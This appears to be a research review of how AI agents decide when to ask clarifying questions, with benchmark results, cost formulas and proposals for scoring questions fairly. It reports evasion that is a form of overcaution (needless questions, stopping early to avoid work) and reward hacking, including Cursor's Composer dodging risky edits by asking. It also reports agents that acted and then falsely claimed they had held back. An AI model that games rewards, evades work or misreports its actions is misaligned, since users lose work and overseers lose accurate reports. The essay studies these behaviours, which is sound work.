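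REVOIR needs many model calls for each decision. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tries a less compute-intensive way to estimate whether the agent has understood the request. A single confidence score doesn't show whether the agent is unsure because the next step is hard or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. Matsnev therefore has the agent report its confidence in the next step separately from its doubt about the request, and ask a question when that doubt passes a threshold.

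Half the tasks in Matsnev's tests lacked essential details. On simulated household tasks, the method raised F1, which penalises both needless and missed questions, by an average of 73% across five models compared with using a single confidence score. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess could do. The agent would treat a missing shirt colour and a missing bank account number alike if it were equally unsure about them.

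### When it is better to act first

Users can often correct an agent after seeing its work. Suppose the user always notices a wrong reading, and that putting it right costs k, which covers the user's explanation and the repeated work. An agent that acts first incurs this cost only when its guess is wrong, or (1 − p)k on average. An agent that asks first pays c every time. If both routes end in a correct result, asking first is better only when:

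(1 − p)k > c

If correcting the agent takes the user no more effort than answering a question, the agent should act first whenever it has any chance of guessing right. If a correction takes five times as much effort, the agent should ask when its chance of guessing right is below 0.8.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on CondAmbigQA by letting simulated users correct the answers. REVOIR used only two to four clarifications per conversation, counting both questions and corrections, and scored 0.56 to 0.57. With the same small model, every other method used more clarifications than it had when users could not correct its first answer. The version that rewarded lower uncertainty scored slightly higher, at 0.58, but used 6.9 clarifications.

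The simulated user checked every answer against the intended reading. A real user who receives a plausible sales figure may never find out that the agent used a different definition of a sale. Acting first is therefore much safer when the agent states which reading it chose, though agents seldom did so in the *Ambig-DS* tests.

### How much missing details cost

To apply the rule, an agent needs some idea of p and r. Pu and colleagues measured something close to both with LHAW, a three-stage method that removes details from tasks agents could already do.

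In the first stage, a language model divides the instruction into separate pieces of information. It rates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it, and gives priority to pieces that matter and are hard to guess. In the next stage, a model removes one or two of these pieces. Agents then attempt the shortened task several times, and the outcomes determine its category:

- outcome-critical: every attempt fails
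- divergent: some attempts succeed, but they don't all end in the same state
- benign: every attempt reaches the same successful result
- new task: every attempt fails the original test in the same way, and a language model judges that the agents did what the shortened instruction asked.

For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" creates a new task. An agent that lists all users has followed the new instruction but would fail the original test. Pu and colleagues discard these cases, so their results don't cover complete requests that the original grader would score unfairly.

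Pu and colleagues made 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The published collection has 285 variants, drawn from TheAgentCompany, SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that agents do with online tools. It contains 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common each kind is in ordinary requests.

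Agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the removed details. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas variants that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in at least one of three attempts. Its score with full instructions is 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks it had solved.

| Variants | Full instructions | Details removed, no questions | Details removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
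| Outcome-critical (50) | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent (30) | 100% | 73% | 77% |
| Benign (20) | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All (100) | 100% | 47% | 78% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the outcome-critical variants, where the option to ask raised success by 56 points. It added only four points on the divergent variants, which wouldn't offset a cost of 0.1 per question if w = 0. GPT-5.2's success on the benign variants fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, though that is a difference of only two tasks. Pu and colleagues could run a task repeatedly to learn which kind it was, but a working agent has to judge this before it has seen any outcome.

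Even when it could ask a well-informed user, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 30% of the outcome-critical variants. Some agents didn't ask, and others asked poor questions. A language model that reviewed the runs found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. The most common fault it found was asking several questions in one message. A busy user might not consider that a fault, because two questions in one message interrupt them only once.

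The value of a question also depends on the agent asking it. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and the option to ask raised its score from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11%, and its score stayed at 79%. Claude had less to gain, since it solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants without asking, while GPT-5.2 solved none. It may have inferred the missing details from the code or memorized the public fixes. But even with the option to ask, it failed more than half of these variants, so it probably asked too little.

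These models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on HiL-Bench, where asking is the only way to get the missing details. The size of the gains in LHAW is therefore out of date, but the method of measuring them is not.

### How many questions are enough

Pu and colleagues also divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 gained 32 points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 31, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained about twice as much per question. This suggests GPT-5.2 could have asked far fewer questions.

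However, the average gain per question can be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18% of its runs and gained less than five points. An agent can raise its average by asking only the most obviously useful questions and skipping other worthwhile ones. Under the rule, it should ask the next question whenever it is worth its cost, even if this lowers the average.

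In another experiment, Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. One described a supervisor waiting to answer questions, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The score in the table gives partial credit for finished steps.

| Described user | Questions in 300 runs | Points gained from asking |
|---|---|---|
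| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

As Pu and colleagues point out, the agent accepted a higher risk of failure when interruptions seemed burdensome. We can also use the table to estimate how much the extra questions helped. With no description, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the executive and scored 6.6 points higher. Across 300 runs, that gain equals about 20 full tasks, or 0.32 of a task per extra question. With the supervisor, it asked 80 more questions than with no description and scored 2.3 points higher, a gain of about 0.09 of a task per extra question.

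At a cost c of 0.1 per question, the extra 62 questions were clearly worth asking, but the extra 80 were not quite worth asking. Those 80 might be worth asking if the supervisor has nothing else to do, since c would then be lower. A difference of two points could also be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show that the agent weighed the downsides of asking for itself, because the descriptions specified how readily it should ask. But the agent did distinguish between tasks, asking almost one question per run about outcome-critical tasks when the supervisor was waiting and 0.22 per run about benign tasks when the user was the executive.

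### Recognising that something is missing

An agent can apply the rule only if it notices that it might be wrong. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full issue.

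When the instructions required agents to ask clarifying questions, every model solved more of the shortened issues, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full information, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Without that instruction, the models almost never asked.

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full or a shortened issue and let it choose whether to ask questions. They varied how strongly the prompt encouraged asking.

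| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked about a full issue | Didn't ask about a shortened issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

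Encouraging most models to ask questions changed how often they asked but didn't make them much better at recognising when to ask. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both asked fewer unnecessary questions and missed fewer necessary ones under strong encouragement than under the neutral prompt.

Switching Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the neutral to the moderate prompt would produce 72 more useful questions and 24 more needless ones in a set of 100 shortened and 100 full issues. Under the rule, with a penalty of 0.1 per question and w = 0, these 96 questions are worth asking if each useful one raises the chance of success by at least 13 percentage points. The strong prompt isn't worth using for this model because it adds needless questions without catching more of the shortened issues.

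Some of the questions about full issues may have been warranted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues assumed that SWE-bench Verified contains only complete descriptions, but later audits found many with missing requirements. The study also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that found a gap later would appear to have missed it.

An agent can save the user's time by exploring the code before asking questions. The two Claude Sonnet models did this, then asked about what they couldn't find there, mainly how the program should behave. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0, often about details it could have looked up, and obtained only slightly more information. In the rule, exploring raises p without requiring anything from the user.

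How far an agent should explore before asking the user depends on how well it explores. DeepSeek-v2 solved 13% of issues when the user told it which files to change and 5% when it had to find them. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% when told and 61% when it had to find them. The agents chose when to ask which files to change, so the issues in each group may differ in difficulty. But it makes sense that a weaker agent would gain more from asking about something a stronger one can find.

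### When to ask during a long task

A clarifying question can become less useful as the work goes on. An agent that learns halfway through that the user wanted fiscal quarters instead of calendar quarters may have to rebuild the whole report. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this loss with 84 LHAW variants and more than 6,000 runs. They turned off the agents' ability to ask and inserted the missing detail at a fixed point in the run. This separates the effect of timing from an agent's skill at asking.

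The loss was expected to depend on how much of the work relies on the missing detail. Nearly every step depends on the goal, but only some steps depend on a particular input, such as a file or data source. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
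| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through a run as at the start, but most of its benefit was gone by 30% and all of it by 70%. Information about inputs lost value more gradually and still helped slightly at the halfway point. Agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring, but they have more trouble undoing work towards the wrong goal.

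Gulati and colleagues' results don't support their general claim that supplying information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. The claim holds for inputs on MCP-Atlas, most clearly at the 90% point, but on SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals and inputs still helped considerably. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 model-task pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

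An agent should ask about an unclear goal before starting, but it should look for a missing file or setting before asking about it. Some gaps appear only during the work, as in HiL-Bench, and the agent should then ask before it builds anything on a guess.

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks in which agents could choose whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with the first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. This is much too late for questions about goals, judging by the MCP-Atlas results. On TheAgentCompany, however, the timing of information about goals made almost no difference, because agents solved only about 20% of these tasks even with full instructions.

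How often a model asks depends heavily on its tasks and instructions, so a rate reported without them means little. On other variants from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs.

### How often deployed agents ask

Two studies of real use differ on how often coding agents ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

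*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, about 69% of them with Claude Code. In those sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.

Their data come from open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, while Anthropic's come from users of Claude Code in general. They and Anthropic may also have counted different things as requests for clarification. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agent asks when it should, but it acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

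By Anthropic's count, 35% of Claude Code's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% asked for diagnostic information or test results, and 12% requested missing passwords or access. Only 13% sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Benchmarks built around missing details therefore cover only part of what agents ask about in practice.

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Many of these complaints were probably about faulty code, which a question wouldn't have prevented, so the figure doesn't show that Claude Code should ask far more often. Even if every complaint were due to a wrong reading, the agent would have read about 54% of prompts correctly (p ≈ 0.54), and asking first would be worthwhile only if a correction took more than about twice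 as much effort as an answer.

On most turns, correcting a wrong reading probably takes little time, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the user could then say what to change. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted 55 minutes or more, and a wrong reading at the start of one could waste most of an hour. There is also a strong case for asking before actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, which developers use to build their own agents on Claude.

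## Scoring questions without rewarding evasion

A benchmark that lets agents ask questions needs a rule for how those questions affect the score. Without a penalty, an agent has no reason not to ask about everything, and if questions earn credit, it can collect that credit without doing the work. Evasion means asking, hedging or stopping to avoid work or risk when the agent could have gone ahead. It need not be intentional, because training an agent on a poorly designed score could make evasion a habit.

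### How an agent could collect credit cheaply

The simplest way for an agent to evade is to ask a question on every task, even a clear one. This can lower its score as well as waste time. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 different people, who put website tasks into their own words and answered the agent's questions. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before it acted. Its task completion on the reworded requests barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. But on action tasks where it already had the full original instruction, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472 (from 21 of 36 tasks to 17). The simulated user had answered the extra questions with constraints that weren't in the instruction. The grader still checked for the original result, so in some of those four failures the agent may have done exactly what the user had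 just requested.

An agent can also ask vague questions, such as "Could you tell me more about what you need?", which leave the user to work out what is missing. *iPrefBench (2026)*, a benchmark of agents that operate phones, reports a milder version. Agents sometimes asked which colour or seating section the user wanted without listing the choices shown on the screen, so the user had to look them up.

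Bundled questions are harder to judge because they can save the user interruptions. But if a benchmark deducts points for each message, an agent can put ten questions in one message and cover every possible gap for a single penalty. The judge in *iPrefBench* splits each message into separate requests for information and checks each one against a list of things only the user could know. Deducting points for each request would remove the scoring advantage of bundling.

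Pu and colleagues flag questions that the instruction or the files already answer, and separately flag repeated questions. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, nine models asked 609 questions, of which 24% targeted a requirement that the user had left out. The rest weren't necessarily evasive, since an agent may have good reason to confirm a detail before it spends money or sends a message.

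Lastly, an agent can ask and then stop. A grader can't treat every stop as evasion, because users sometimes want the agent to stop. Li and colleagues examined 1,230 cases in which an agent scored lower on a reworded request than on the original. In 11.2% of them, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a review first, and the grader marked this as a failure. In one such case, MiniMax M3 prepared an offer to a freelancer without sending it, and it failed the task even though the simulated user rated it five out of five. In another 9.7% of cases, the agent stopped without being asked to, and these are the ones to check for evasion.

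### A score in which questions earn nothing

A simple rule deals with most of these tricks. A finished, correct task earns one point, each question costs a fixed amount c, and a question earns nothing by itself:

score = correct results − c × questions asked

Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are clear and the other 40 each have two equally likely readings, only one of which the user wants. Assume that the agent does every task correctly once it has the right reading, that the user always gives a useful answer when asked, and that a wrong result carries no extra penalty.

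| What the agent does | Correct results | Questions | Score if c = 0.1 | Score if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Asks on every task, then finishes | 100 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Asks only when the task is unclear, then finishes | 100 | 40 | 96 | 88 |
| Asks on every task, then stops | 0 | 100 | −10 | −30 |

The agent that asks only when it needs to scores highest at both penalties for asking. Asking on every task beats guessing only at the lower penalty, because at the higher one 100 questions lose more points than the 20 extra correct results gain.

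This rule doesn't need a judge to rate the questions, because each one lowers the agent's score by 0.1. A vague question gets no useful answer to make up for the penalty, and a question that the files could have answered doesn't improve the result. The benchmark only has to count questions in a way that stops agents from reducing the penalty by bundling several into one.

The table probably overstates the score of the agent that asks on every task, because it leaves out any harm from needless questions. If those questions made the agent fail one in ten clear tasks, its score would drop from 90 to 84 at the lower penalty for asking.

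The rule fails if an agent can earn the point just by asking a question. Suppose the grader passes a task when the agent either produces the right result or asks a question, and still deducts 0.1 per question. An agent that asks on every task and then stops would score 90, the same as an agent that asks and then finishes all 100 tasks, and more than the guesser, which got 80 right.

Giving this credit only on the 40 unclear tasks doesn't solve the problem. An agent could finish the 60 clear tasks, ask a question about each of the others, and stop. It would score 96, the same as the agent that finished everything, but the original rule would give it 56. If the point for asking were added to the point for the result, an agent that asked on every task would score 190, while one that asked only when necessary would score 136.

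### Ask-F1

Some benchmarks score the questions separately from the results. In the HiL-Bench paper, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) define a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target one of the planted gaps, or blockers. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

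Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one example, a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, while the agent's Ask-F1 is about 14.5%.

The table shows their results for four models from early 2026. These figures are older than the HiL-Bench pass rates given earlier, and some have since changed by several points. For example, the precision of Gemini 3.1 Pro on database tasks is 36% in the revised results.

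| Model | Database: precision | Database: recall | Database: Ask-F1 | Coding: precision | Coding: recall | Coding: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 69.2% | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38.0% | 23.0% | 28.7% | 60.6% | 30.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.0% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 56.6% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 28.2% |

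Unlike a pass rate, the two shares show how a model fell short. On coding tasks, most of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were good, but it asked only 1.5 per task and missed about three-quarters of the blockers. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per coding task, and most were irrelevant.

Yet Claude Opus 4.6 also passed the most coding tasks in these results, 12% against 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though its Ask-F1 was the lowest of the four. Similarly, Trinh and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved about 20% of all tasks on the leaderboard, with Ask-F1 scores of 30% and 43% respectively. A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always come with a higher pass rate because an agent can resolve most of a task's blockers and still fail.

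Ask-F1 can even give a higher score to an agent that fails than to one that passes. Suppose a task has five blockers. One agent asks four good questions but misses the fifth blocker, so it fails with an Ask-F1 of 89%. A second agent asks seven questions, two of them useless, resolves all five blockers and passes with an Ask-F1 of 83%. Under the rule that subtracts 0.1 per question, the first agent would score −0.4 and the second 0.3.

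An agent can also raise its Ask-F1 by repeating itself, because precision counts every question that targets a blocker, even if the agent has already asked about that blocker. Suppose an agent resolves four of five blockers with four good questions and also asks four useless ones. Its precision is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 62%. If it then asks each good question nine more times, 40 of its 44 questions count as relevant and its Ask-F1 rises to 85%, even though it still asked the four useless questions. Elfeki and colleagues evidently saw this problem, because the reward they used for training subtracts points for duplicates. Ask-F1 has no such penalty, but counting only the first question about each blocker would prevent this.

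*When and What to Ask (2026)* also tests whether models seek clarification. It measures a related fault, unnecessary questioning, as the share of conversations in which a model asks at least one question after it has everything it needs.

The remaining problem is that HiL-Bench has no clear tasks to test whether agents ask needless questions. Ask-F1 couldn't score a clear task on its own, because with no blockers to resolve, recall is zero divided by zero. The large gain that Trinh and colleagues got by ordering Codex to ask may reflect better judgement about what information is missing or just a habit of asking, and only clear tasks could distinguish the two.

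HiL-Bench already has a complete version of each task, because it ran the agents with all the missing details supplied. It could also offer the question tool in those runs and count how often agents use it.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into its benchmark, which has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act on one task in each pair and hold back on the other, and the two tasks differ by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. In one pair, the user wants a briefing on a draft policy but first asks the agent to confirm that the approved version is from 2024. In the task where the agent should hold back, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

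There are eight reasons for an agent to hold back. It can spot five before it starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, conflicting constraints, high stakes, and tools that can't do the job. The other three appear during the work: a failed tool, conflicting evidence, and an unexpected risk.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

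For tasks that change something, the grader first checks whether the agent took the critical action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A language model, GPT-5.4, then judges whether the agent's final message refuses or asks for clarification. The two checks have to agree. For tasks that only require a report, the grader uses only GPT-5.4's judgement.

| Model | Acted correctly | Held back correctly | Both versions correct |
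|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, though its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was negligible and newer models have since appeared. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly most often of these three, but it also went ahead on more than half of the tasks where it should have held back. On ambiguous requests, the category closest to the French Grand Prix question, the best model, GLM-5, handled only 53.3% of the pairs correctly.

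Grading the agent's final message as well as its actions made a difference. In 17.8% of the runs on tasks where agents should have held back, the agent took no critical action but didn't tell the user why. A grader that checked only the state of the environment would have passed these runs when the task involved changing something. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. For example, some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

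Paired scores are limited because half of the tasks call for restraint, probably far more than in ordinary work. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are level on the paired score, but if only 10% of tasks called for restraint, Gemini would handle about 88% of all tasks correctly and Claude about 77%. Claude might still be the better choice if a wrong action does much more harm than a needless refusal. The paired score is good evidence of whether an agent can tell the two kinds of task apart, but a user also needs to know how common each kind is.

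A second limit, which matters more for questions, is that Liu and colleagues count a request for clarification that ends the run as a correct way to hold back. This makes sense when the tools can't do the job, since no reply would help. But when the request is ambiguous, a reply would let the agent finish, and the benchmark has no simulated user to give one. An agent that asks and then stops therefore gets full credit, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it would have used the answer.

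The obvious extension is to add a user who replies, and to pass the agent only if it finishes the task. Tao and colleagues come close to this in DiscoBench. Of the steps where an agent asks a question, they record the share where it asks the right one and the share where it also then gets past the step. An agent that always asks the right question but ignores the answers would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

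Unpaired tasks can provide a check that takes less work to build. *When and What to Ask* uses a mix of clear and vague tasks, and reports how often a model asks about the vague ones and how often it answers the clear ones directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify? (2026)* tests a small model, trained to ask about ambiguous requests, on two sets of ordinary general-knowledge questions. The model asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. Asking may have been appropriate for some of those questions, because they contained words with several meanings or didn't specify a time period. The ideal rate is hard to know without a matched clear version of each question.

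### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

The case for changing how benchmarks score questions resembles an older argument about how they score answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, a student should always guess, since a guess might earn a point and a blank can't. Most benchmarks score models this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to bluff.

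Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and announce the penalty. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The penalty is 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9. If an agent's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so an honest "I don't know" is the best response below the threshold.

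The parallel with questions holds when nobody answers them, as in most agent benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues list requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit.

But unlike "I don't know," a question can lead to a finished task. A model will never give up unless the scoring somehow favors giving up over guessing wrong, for instance by penalizing wrong answers. An agent that asks can still earn the whole point by using the reply. In the 100-task example, asking when necessary scored higher than guessing, even though wrong results carried no extra penalty. So a benchmark can make questions worthwhile just by providing someone who answers them, without giving points for asking.

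Another difference is that the uncertainty is about the request rather than the facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They say this doesn't fit their analysis, which judges an answer from the prompt and the response alone. A model with complete information about both kinds of phone could still answer about the wrong one. Their confidence threshold can help in such cases only if the model's confidence reflects uncertainty about the request as well as the facts.

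Asking a question and answering "I don't know" also need to be scored differently. "I don't know" can earn zero without rewarding evasion, since a model that always says it ends up with zero. If questions carried no penalty, the agent that asked about all 100 tasks would score 100, the same as the agent that asked about only the 40 unclear ones, and the benchmark would not discourage unnecessary questions.

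A benchmark can combine the two ideas by deducting points for wrong results as well as for questions. With a penalty of 1 for wrong results, the agent that always guesses falls from 80 to 60 in the example, and the others keep their scores. If no user is available, guessing between the two readings has an expected score of zero, the same as stopping. With a larger penalty, stopping is the right choice and should not count as evasion.

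### Who should set the cost of a question

The penalty for asking a question, c, is a judgement about the user's time, so the benchmark's designers can't discover it from the tasks. They can estimate it roughly by dividing the time it takes to answer by the time the finished task saves. If an answer takes two minutes and the task saves 20, c is 0.1. If the task saves an eight-hour day, c is about 0.004, so the agent should ask much more readily. This estimate leaves out the disruption to the user's work, and the delay if the user is asleep or in a meeting.

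The user or the company that deploys the agent knows these things best, but the designers of a public benchmark have to choose one setting for everybody. Kalai and colleagues face the same difficulty with penalties for wrong answers. Ideally the penalties would match the real harm, but that varies with the problem, the application and the users. They conclude that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is acceptable as long as the instructions state it, since a model can then adapt. The same should hold for questions. It would be unfair to penalise an agent for a fourth question when it had no way to know whether the user was a patient supervisor or a busy executive.

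Designers often decide how much questions count against an agent without telling the agent. Pu and colleagues, for example, flag an agent for excessive cost when it asks at least three questions and its "cost-efficiency" is below 0.3. The flag is useful for comparing runs, but a hospital and a games studio would probably choose different cut-offs.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *One More Turn, Less Regret* how much a penalty can matter. They gave models ambiguous questions, let each model ask a simulated user up to five questions, and then checked whether it had identified the intended meaning. A model earns 1 point for the correct meaning. It loses points for every token (roughly a word or part of one) it writes, and for certain faults, such as asking about something irrelevant or continuing to ask once the meaning is clear. In the table, the scores for half and double the penalty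 are recalculated from the published averages, assuming the models would have behaved the same way.

| Model | Intended meaning found | Average questions | Score at half the price | Published score | Score at double the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75% | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
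| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 score almost the same when words are penalised at the published rate. Gemini leads slightly if the rate is lower, and GPT-4.1 leads if it is higher. Each ranking suits a different user, so neither is the true one. Llama 4 Scout finds the intended meaning about as often as GPT-4.1 but comes last of the four at every rate, because it asks more questions and makes more of the penalised mistakes.

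Penalizing tokens discourages long, bundled messages, but it also penalizes text that has little to do with questions. K2-Think V2 found the intended meaning 74% of the time but scored −4.24. It asked about twice as many questions as Llama 4 Scout, but its token penalty was 21 times higher, so most of the lost points must have come from how much it wrote. Ta and colleagues also subtract points when the simulated user gives an uncertain or off-topic reply, which may not be the model's fault. They acknowledge that different applications need different trade-offs, and that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

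The penalty for asking a question can also shape agents' behaviour once developers train on the score. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models (2026)* reports that the size of the reward for answering "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The penalty for questions may similarly determine how often future agents interrupt people.

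Leaderboards can let readers choose their own penalty per question, c, by publishing the counts behind each score: the number of correct results and the number of questions asked on clear and on unclear tasks. In the 100-task example, c must be below 0.2 for the agent that asks on every task to outscore the agent that guesses, so a reader choosing between those two would need a fairly good estimate of c. The agent that asks only when necessary outscores both at any c between 0 and 0.5.

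## What agents learn when they are trained to ask

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, or reward. If asking a needless question or stopping early scores better than doing the work, the model will do so more and more often.

*real time rl for composer*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes how the company's model, Composer, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

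Researchers have tried several rewards meant to teach agents to ask useful questions without this side effect. The rewards differ mainly in what counts as useful.

### Rewards for hitting a known gap

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, with a reward based on HiL-Bench's list of the gaps, or blockers, planted in each task. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or asked about a blocker it had already resolved. At the end of the task, it also received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a model that asked one good question about each would score 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, and a model that never asked would score 0.

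The penalty for repeated questions closes a loophole in Ask-F1, but the reward penalizes useless questions only lightly. With four blockers, asking about a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward as long as more than about 15% of the questions identify a new blocker. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model finishes the task, so a model that asked about every blocker and then stopped would get full marks.

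The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this. Elfeki and colleagues trained it separately on 120 coding tasks and 120 database tasks, and tested it on 30 others of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though by less. The paper shows the gains only in a chart, and with 30 test tasks of each kind, a single task changes the share solved by more than three percentage points.

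Elfeki and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning tricks for one kind of task. The higher precision supports this conclusion, since a model that had only learned to ask more would probably have asked worse questions. But every task of both kinds has several gaps and offers the same tool for asking, so the model may partly have learned that something is always missing.

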